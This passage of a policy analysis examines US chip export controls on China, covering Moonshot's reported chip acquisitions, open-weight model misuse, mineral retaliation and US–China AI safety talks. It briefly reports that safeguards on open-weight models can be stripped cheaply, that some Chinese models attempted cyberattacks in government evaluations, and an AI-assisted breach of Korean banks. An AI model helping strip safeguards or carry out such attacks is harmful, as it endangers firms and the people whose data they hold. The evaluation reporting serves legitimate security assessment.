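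Such statements deserve some caution, since a developer that wants permission to import chips benefits from complaining. The companies' actions are more convincing. Kratsios claimed that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell-generation chip that it could not legally buy, and had used more of them in Thailand. Ferreira (2026), in *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*, points out that the company would have evaded Chinese import controls as well as American export controls. Chen (2026), in *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4*, reported that Moonshot wanted still more Blackwell chips for its next, larger model.

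*Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026) reports that in November Moonshot approached European companies that rent out Nvidia chips, which was legal at the time. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* adds that Moonshot mainly wanted capacity for running models but also asked about training clusters. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) summarizes a Bloomberg report about an agreement for 32 servers inside China, which would hold 256 chips if each had the usual eight. Moonshot disputes the documents.

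If the American account is right, Kimi K3 is poor evidence that controls don't matter. It is the model critics most often cite to show that China is catching up, but it would have depended on American chips that the controls failed to keep from Moonshot. It would then be evidence of weak enforcement and continued dependence on American chips, and would show almost nothing about what Moonshot could do with Huawei's chips alone.

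The November 19, 2026, rule on remote access threatened this supply. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas compute. A developer's newest model is three months old on average if it releases every six months, and six months old if it releases once a year. The change would therefore add about three months to Moonshot's typical lag, even if each new model were as close to the frontier at release as before.

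Z.ai was already late with GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion weights that it had planned to release in November. The Business Times' sources expected the new rule to push the launch into 2027, and one of them partly blamed the delay on American companies' better defenses against distillation. Meanwhile, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion weights, and claimed that a new design let the model match others three or four times as large.

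These are forecasts that unnamed people made a week after the rule took effect. One early sign from the market was that the price of renting a B300 fell 7 percent between the end of October and late November, to $7.19 an hour, and data centers in Asia were looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, suggested that the Chinese lag could reach nine months. If it does, it will be hard to tell how much the chip rules contributed, because American companies were closing off distillation at the same time.

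### Did the controls make Chinese AI more open?

Most leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, while the best American models stay closed. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* examines whether American policy encouraged this. It combines Chinese policy documents, a database of model releases, scientific papers, US patents and records from GitHub, the site where programmers share code.

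Its main test measures how often developers copied software projects in the five weeks around each of four American measures: the CHIPS Act of August 2022, which subsidizes American chip factories, and the export rules of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. It compares language-model projects with other projects, and Chinese activity with American activity, to remove the effect of any general increase in activity worldwide or in China. The remaining increase, specific to language-model projects, was larger in China than in the United States.

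The first of the design's two serious weaknesses is how it identifies Chinese developers. The study didn't have the nationality of most developers, so it assigned copies made before 18:00 to China and later ones to the United States. GitHub's public records use Greenwich time. On that clock, the 18 hours assigned to China include the whole European working day and the morning in New York.

The comparison's other weakness is that it can't remove the effect of DeepSeek's release of V3 on December 26, 2024, 24 days after the last of the four measures, because the release affected language models in China in particular. Chinese developers would have rushed to copy DeepSeek's code that week whatever BIS had done.

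The study also found that China published more papers on making AI cheaper to train and run, relative to the United States, after October 2022. But it compared numbers of papers, and Chinese AI research as a whole was growing quickly, so shares of each country's papers would have been a better measure. The study describes its results as "associated" with American policy and does not claim to show that the controls caused them.

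China's policy documents suggest that the practice of publishing model weights has origins that predate the export controls. The "Internet Plus" strategy encouraged open innovation in 2015, and the Five-Year Plan for 2021 to 2025 promoted open-source communities. The controls may still have contributed by making chips scarcer, since a company with few chips can publish its weights and let customers run the model on their own hardware. But a company little known abroad would have reason to publish even without a shortage, to gain recognition.

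### Published weights and misuse

Export controls on chips for China don't stop criminals elsewhere from running Chinese models, which don't need much hardware. The 320 billion weights of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 take up 320 gigabytes when stored at 8 bits each, and they fit in the memory of three H200s. In November, a server with eight B300s rented for about $1,400 a day.

A company that publishes a model can train it to refuse dangerous requests, but it can't monitor or ban people who run the model on their own computers. The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the CCP investigated American companies' use of Chinese models. According to the resulting report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026), removing the safeguards from Z.ai's newest model costs a few thousand dollars of compute.

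Attackers may not need to do that. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most questions with an obviously malicious purpose, but refused none of the ten tasks that required building working attacks on software flaws. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than American models did, though fewer than other Chinese models. CAISI scored the answers for detail, not correctness. In July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Kimi K3's safeguards hadn't stopped it from attempting attacks either.

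Kimi K3 was not yet as dangerous as the best American models. It never gained full control of the target program in 41 attempts, while the strongest models did so in about 20. In an attack on a simulated company network, it completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten tries, on a network with no active defenders.

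The gap then narrowed quickly. In August, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai was holding back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because of the model's skill at exploiting software flaws. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company tested the model with outside security partners, then published the weights under a license that lets anyone use them. By September, according to the House committees, an American developer had found Z.ai's newest open-weight model about as good at building attacks as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which had been too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

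Those months are useful to defenders. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the lag of open-weight models behind closed ones as time for companies to prepare, by using the best closed models to find and fix their weaknesses before everyone has similar tools. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten for most of 2025. If chip controls delay releases from a laboratory such as Moonshot by three months, they give defenders up to three more months to prepare.

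South Korea's banks show what happens when defenders don't use the time. Starting in late September, an attacker used AI to break into a series of financial firms. Park (2026), in *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*, reports that regulators later found security deficiencies at 130 of the 555 firms they reviewed. The security company CrowdStrike concluded that the attacker mostly used an automated hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. Lee (2026), in *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*, reports that the attacker also used GLM-5.3, xAI's Grok 4.6 and Anthropic's Claude Code. Without Chinese weights, the attacker would still have had American products, but the companies that make them could have closed the attacker's accounts.

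The controls make misuse worse if they push Chinese developers to publish models they would otherwise have kept closed. The study of openness shows that the evidence for this is thin, and the trend toward open release may be reversing. The House committees note that some new Chinese licenses require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. The committees propose that the United States build a competitive open-weight alternative. That would reduce American companies' dependence on China, but a hacker can strip the safeguards from American weights as easily as from Chinese ones.

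### The missing comparison

Nobody can observe how China would have developed without the chip controls, and it was already trying to make its own chips before they began. Huawei announced the first Ascend processor for training AI in October 2018, and SMIC was shipping 7-nanometer chips by 2021. Not everything the two companies have done since October 2022 should therefore be attributed to BIS.

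The United States began restricting Huawei in 2019 and SMIC in 2020, so some of the Chinese effort before 2022 may also have been a reaction to American pressure. Epoch's series on the lag begins in 2023, after the first rule, so it can't be used to compare the lag before and after the controls. A seven-month lag could mean the controls succeeded, if China would otherwise have drawn level, or failed, if the lag would have been seven months anyway.

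Comparing AI chips with other industries could help separate the effect of US export controls from that of Chinese industrial policy. Beijing's 2015 "Made in China 2025" plan aimed to replace imports in ten sectors, including chips, robots, aircraft and electric vehicles. The United States restricted some of these far more than others. If Chinese suppliers' share of the home market rose faster after 2022 in AI chips than in lightly restricted products with similar state support, the controls probably contributed. If it rose at about the same rate, industrial policy would explain most of the increase.

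A Chinese company has changed its buying habits if it keeps choosing Huawei chips when it could buy Nvidia's at a similar price and officials haven't told it which to buy. The strong demand for Nvidia's H200s in 2026, while Beijing kept most of them out, suggests that state policy is the main reason for the move to Chinese chips. That policy could partly be a response to US policy, and records of when and why officials set their purchasing targets would help show how much.

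The November rule may provide the best test so far of how the controls affect Chinese models, once the grace period for existing data centers ends in February 2027. Some Chinese developers rely heavily on rented foreign chips, while others mostly use chips in China. If the controls matter, the first group should fall behind the second during 2027, with longer gaps between releases or smaller models. Stronger defenses against distillation should affect both groups, so the difference between them would mostly reflect compute. The comparison would require knowing how much each company had rented before November, which the companies have strong reasons to hide.

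## Retaliation and US–China safety talks

American and Chinese leaders or officials discussed AI risk at six main meetings between 2023 and 2026, and four of those took place within a month after new US restrictions. Critics of the chip controls predicted that the controls would make China less willing to cooperate on AI safety. The dates don't fit the simplest version of that prediction, in which talks break off when Washington tightens the controls and resume when it loosens them.

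| Meeting | Result on AI | Last notable change in US chip policy |
|---|---|---|
| Woodside, California, November 15, 2023 | Agreement to hold government talks | Stricter chip rule, 29 days earlier |
| Geneva, May 14, 2024 | First government talks | Some licenses to supply Huawei revoked, 7 days earlier |
| Lima, November 16, 2024 | Statement on human control of nuclear weapons | Order to TSMC to stop supplying AI chips to Chinese customers, 5 days earlier |
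| Beijing, May 14, 2026 | Agreement to start new talks | Looser H200 rule, 119 days earlier |
| Washington, September 24, 2026 | Regular dialogue and a channel for incidents | Easier sales to the UAE, 76 days earlier |
| Shenzhen, November 19, 2026 | Reported understanding on military AI | Rule on rented chips, 3 days earlier |

The longest gap in the talks, from November 2024 to May 2026, began while the United States was tightening the controls, but it continued for ten months after the United States reopened H20 sales.

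The dates show that Beijing kept its appointments, but not that controls encourage talks, because governments arrange summits months ahead. China has not publicly broken off AI talks over chips, though it has halted other talks over Taiwan. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited the island, China canceled military talks with the United States and suspended talks on climate. In July 2024 it suspended talks on nuclear arms control because of American arms sales to Taiwan.

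### Woodside, Geneva and Lima

At Woodside, Xi Jinping told President Biden that American export controls seriously hurt China's interests and were meant to contain its development. At the same meeting he agreed to government talks on AI. Two weeks earlier, China had joined the United States and other countries in signing the Bletchley Declaration, a British-led statement on the risks of the most advanced AI.

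The talks took place in Geneva the following May and lasted a day. Adrienne Watson, the spokeswoman for the US National Security Council, called them "candid and constructive" and said the American side had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. China's foreign ministry also called the exchange constructive, but said the Chinese side had stated its "stern position" on American restrictions and suppression in AI. Watson didn't mention this complaint in her account. American officials had told reporters before the talks that their technology restrictions weren't open to negotiation.

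No second round followed while Biden was in office. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, attribute the trouble at Geneva to the make-up of the delegations and recommend that both countries pair senior officials with technical experts. The head of the Chinese delegation was the diplomat responsible for North America. His selection could mean that Beijing treated the meeting as part of bilateral relations, in which chips were the main grievance. If so, the controls hindered the Geneva talks, though the American election that autumn would have made a second round difficult anyway.

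The two governments still cooperated in other settings. Each co-sponsored the other's AI resolution at the United Nations in 2024. In Lima that November, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and both governments published the commitment. It is narrow, has no means of verification and probably matched what both militaries already intended, but it remains the clearest written understanding the two countries have reached on a dangerous use of AI. Sixteen days later, BIS restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory. China retaliated by restricting mineral exports but did not withdraw the statement.

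After President Trump returned to office, the United States was often more reluctant than China to cooperate on AI safety. China signed the declaration at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, and the United States refused. American officials objected to international regulation of AI, a concern unrelated to whether China could buy Nvidia chips.

### Minerals for chips

China responded to the controls mainly by restricting exports of materials that other countries need. China produces about 98 percent of the world's raw gallium, which is used in radar and power electronics, and well over half of its germanium, which is used in infrared lenses and optical fiber. In July 2023 the commerce ministry announced that exporters of either metal would need a license from August 1. Chinese customs recorded no exports of either metal in August.

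Later measures followed American actions more closely.

| American action | Chinese response | Days between |
|---|---|---|
| Chip rule, October 17, 2023 | Licenses for some graphite | 3 |
| Memory and equipment rules, December 2, 2024 | Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the US | 1 |
| General tariffs, April 2, 2025 | Licenses for seven rare earths and their magnets | 2 |
| Rule on subsidiaries of listed companies, September 29, 2025 | Much wider rare earth controls | 10 |

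Rare earths are a group of 17 metals used in the magnets of electric motors, missiles and many factory machines, including those that make chips. China refines about 90 percent of them. Its April 2025 response, which was to tariffs, did the most damage to foreign manufacturers, some of which stopped production lines for lack of magnets. Chip controls were only one of the disputes in which China used its dominance in minerals.

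In its October 2025 measures, China borrowed heavily from American law and claimed the same power over foreign-made goods that BIS had been using for three years. The measures would have required a Chinese license for some foreign-made products if certain Chinese rare earth materials made up at least 0.1 percent of their value, so $3,000 worth in a $3 million machine would have been enough. China also planned to decide case by case on exports for making processors at 14 nanometers or below and storage chips with 256 or more layers. BIS had used similar thresholds of 14 nanometers and 128 layers in its 2022 rule.

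### The truce, and what Washington gave up

The Biden administration insisted that it would not trade its export controls for anything. The Trump administration first openly traded controls for concessions in the summer of 2025. In May, it told American suppliers of chip design software, such as Cadence and Synopsys, to stop some sales to China. It lifted those restrictions in July, after China agreed in London to speed up rare earth licenses. That month it also reopened sales of the H20 chip to China, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked to rare earths.

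The larger exchange came that autumn. Until then, Entity List restrictions had applied to a listed company's subsidiary only if BIS listed the subsidiary too. On September 29 BIS extended them to any company at least half owned by listed companies. This would have closed off an easy way for a company such as Huawei to buy through an unlisted subsidiary. China announced its wider rare earth controls ten days later, and Trump then threatened an additional 100 percent tariff.

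Negotiators settled the dispute in Kuala Lumpur, and Trump and Xi confirmed the deal in Busan, South Korea, on October 30. The United States halved a 20 percent tariff linked to fentanyl, suspended port fees on Chinese ships, and suspended the ownership rule for a year from November 10, after it had been in force for 42 days. China suspended its October controls for a year and, separately, its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. It kept the April license requirement for rare earths.

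The truce did not loosen the limits on AI chips, but Washington had given up a tool for enforcing them, and Beijing had learned that pressure over minerals could get a security control removed. In September 2026 the two governments extended the Kuala Lumpur terms, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), and the truce now runs until January 10, 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Mineral shipments had not fully recovered, and the White House said that month that the two countries were still working on American shortages, "with the goal of ensuring shipment levels return to appropriate levels" (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026).

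Supporters of the controls dislike this kind of bargaining because a country that can get a security rule suspended by withholding magnets has a reason to withhold them again. Those who doubt the controls object for other reasons. *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip*, from the British think tank Chatham House, criticizes both the Biden and Trump administrations for treating chips as a prize to withhold or trade, and warns that allies such as Japan and the Netherlands have trouble planning around a policy that keeps changing. People who want safety talks worry that if chips are negotiable in trade talks, every discussion of AI risk can turn into a discussion of chips.

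MacCarthy and Schonander would avoid this by keeping export controls, open-source policy and access to American models out of the AI talks. They want officials to exchange technical practices on narrow shared problems, such as cyberattacks, weapons-related misuse and unreliable systems, without negotiating a treaty. This looks achievable, but it would mean giving up chips as leverage for a safety agreement. Separating the talks would also be hard with the current negotiators, because Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent handled both tariffs and AI for the United States in 2026, and the September exchanges on AI took place during trade consultations (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026).

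### The agreements of 2026

AI returned to the agenda when Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026. Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, announced afterward that they had agreed on a government dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* noted that the White House hadn't yet formally announced the dialogue, although Trump had told Fox News that he and Xi had discussed guardrails.

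One person quoted in the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) expected the two sides to settle only basic terms at their first meeting, such as what counts as a frontier model. By the end of Xi's visit to Washington in September, both governments had gone somewhat further and published an agreement to hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

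The two versions match closely but use different terms for the technology. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", while China's list of outcomes refers to AI throughout. More important, neither version defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear what would be serious enough to justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

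Suppose a Chinese laboratory finds that a model it is testing has broken into a foreign bank. Under a broad definition of a reportable incident, China would have to warn the United States at once, which would also reveal what the model can do. Rivals will tend to prefer a narrow definition, which would protect the laboratory's secrets but might delay the warning until the bank noticed.

American officials also limited the dialogue's ambitions. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). On November 10 Bessent said he expected the two countries to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). That would be the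 most useful part of the dialogue for preventing accidents, since a developer can use a better test regardless of how its government views its rivals.

Six days later the Commerce Department announced its rule on rented chips. China's commerce ministry said the rule departed from the consensus between the two leaders, and threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). The foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion. Xi met Trump in Shenzhen on November 19, as planned. Xi called for closer communication on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The article mentions neither the chip rule nor any agreement about military AI.

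Bessent announced that agreement the next day in a television interview. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made with the technology, and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. A drone that picks its own target in a small skirmish would break the first version but might satisfy the second. No written statement released after the talks included the agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). Neither side has explained how it would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

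The Shenzhen understanding therefore covers much more than the Lima statement but carries less weight. China has published its commitment on nuclear weapons, but the evidence that it made one on other weapons comes from an American official's description.

### Chinese views of the controls

Chinese officials have objected to the controls in similar terms since 2022, but by 2026 they were also describing the relationship they wanted instead. After the Washington summit, Foreign Minister Wang Yi said "fairness" between the two countries meant cooperation in which neither seeks "unilateral absolute advantage" (Xinhua, *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship*, 2026). This is close to a direct rejection of Jake Sullivan's aim of the largest possible lead. When the three chip bills became part of the Senate's defense bill in July, Chinese embassy spokesman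 Liu Chang told Chow that the United States should stop "politicising, weaponising and ideologising" trade and technology.

Commentators in China argued that China had the leverage. Asia Times (2026) summarizes their view that Washington asked for AI talks because it feared losing its lead, after China had formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, and that further restrictions would only make Chinese companies more self-sufficient. State media have an interest in portraying the United States as anxious, but the American side did propose the incident channel.

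Chinese specialists on AI risk have been more hopeful about cooperation than their government's language on chips suggests. A contributor to a Tsinghua University publication on AI in the two countries writes that unofficial meetings between Chinese and American experts have quietly continued for years despite the tensions. The experts discuss, among other subjects, loss of control over AI systems and the use of AI in cyberattacks and biology. In March 2024, for instance, Chinese scientists including Andrew Yao, a winner of computing's Turing Award, met Western researchers in Beijing and signed a statement on "red lines". One was that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for official cooperation "promising" after the Beijing summit.

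The Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, has also published a warning about extreme AI risks. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay in its November 2026 coverage, argued that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay is not government policy, and its warning also suits a government that wants a say in how Americans develop AI. Still, an official who believes the warning has a reason to talk to Washington whether or not China can buy chips.

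### China's own controls on AI

On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. The draft covers deploying a restricted model abroad but not using one through a website, an app or a programming interface. It exempts technology that developers have already made public. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry expected most AI technology to remain freely exportable and named preventing misuse as one aim. Until the list is final, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

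The draft resembles the American diffusion rule's control on model weights. It has the same weakness against misuse, because both exempt published weights, which are the easiest for criminals to get.

The draft was probably not mainly retaliation. China announced it a month before the rule on rented chips, and Chinese authorities were discussing limits on foreign access to their best models by July (Quartz, 2026). This timing is consistent with China wanting to protect its AI now that it is valuable. China had used its technology export list this way before, adding recommendation algorithms in 2020 while Washington was trying to force the sale of TikTok. Still, the United States had made such controls seem normal, and a licensing system gives Beijing something else to offer or withhold in the next round of trade talks.

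### Why the two governments talked

The record counts against the claim that chip controls prevent talks, but it gives little more support to the claim that they push China to negotiate. If they did, Beijing should have offered safety commitments in exchange for chips, and there is no public sign that it did. It used minerals to win relief from American rules, and when Washington offered the H20 and H200, Beijing discouraged or restricted purchases. China also needed little persuading to discuss safety. In September Xi urged that AI stay under human control while Trump resisted new limits (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026), and each took a similar position again in November (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

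Summit schedules and advances in AI explain the dates better. Five of the six meetings in the table were between the presidents, and the Geneva meeting followed from one of them. AI risk was hardly discussed in 2025, but by 2026 the models had become more capable. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026) cites Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5, which had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades, and Bessent's warning about attacks on American banks. Chinese models would probably soon be able to do the same. Each government then had reason to fear both its own models and the other's.

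Chip controls could still make cooperation less likely, which is a subtler form of the critics' prediction. In *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race* (2026), Boris Babic and Brian Wong of the University of Hong Kong compare AI to a stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only together but either can catch a rabbit alone. Suppose a share of the stag is worth 10, a rabbit is worth 4, and a hunter who waits for the stag alone gets nothing. Cooperating is then the better choice only if the chance that the other hunter will cooperate is above 40 percent (4 ÷ 10). Chip controls can lower that chance by reducing trust. They can also make going alone more attractive to the leader, which is like raising the value of the rabbit. If the rabbit is worth 6, the required chance rises to 60 percent.

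The comparison works for accidents, which both countries want to prevent, but less well for military power, where one side's gain is often the other's loss. It also helps explain what the talks have left out. A limit on training large models would require far more trust than sharing test methods or setting up an alert line, because each side would have to show the other how much compute it has. The controls make that harder for China, because a Chinese company that trained a model on smuggled Blackwells can't declare the chips to inspectors without admitting how it got them, and Beijing would be revealing to Washington which supply routes to close. This is an inference, since the two governments have never discussed inspections.

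The next few weeks will be a clearer test than most past episodes of whether chip controls disrupt US–China AI talks. China has threatened to retaliate against the November rule, the truce expires on January 10, and Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. If China restricts mineral exports but continues the AI dialogue, it will be repeating its response from December 2024. If it suspends the dialogue and cites the chip rule as the reason, critics of the controls will have their first clear example.
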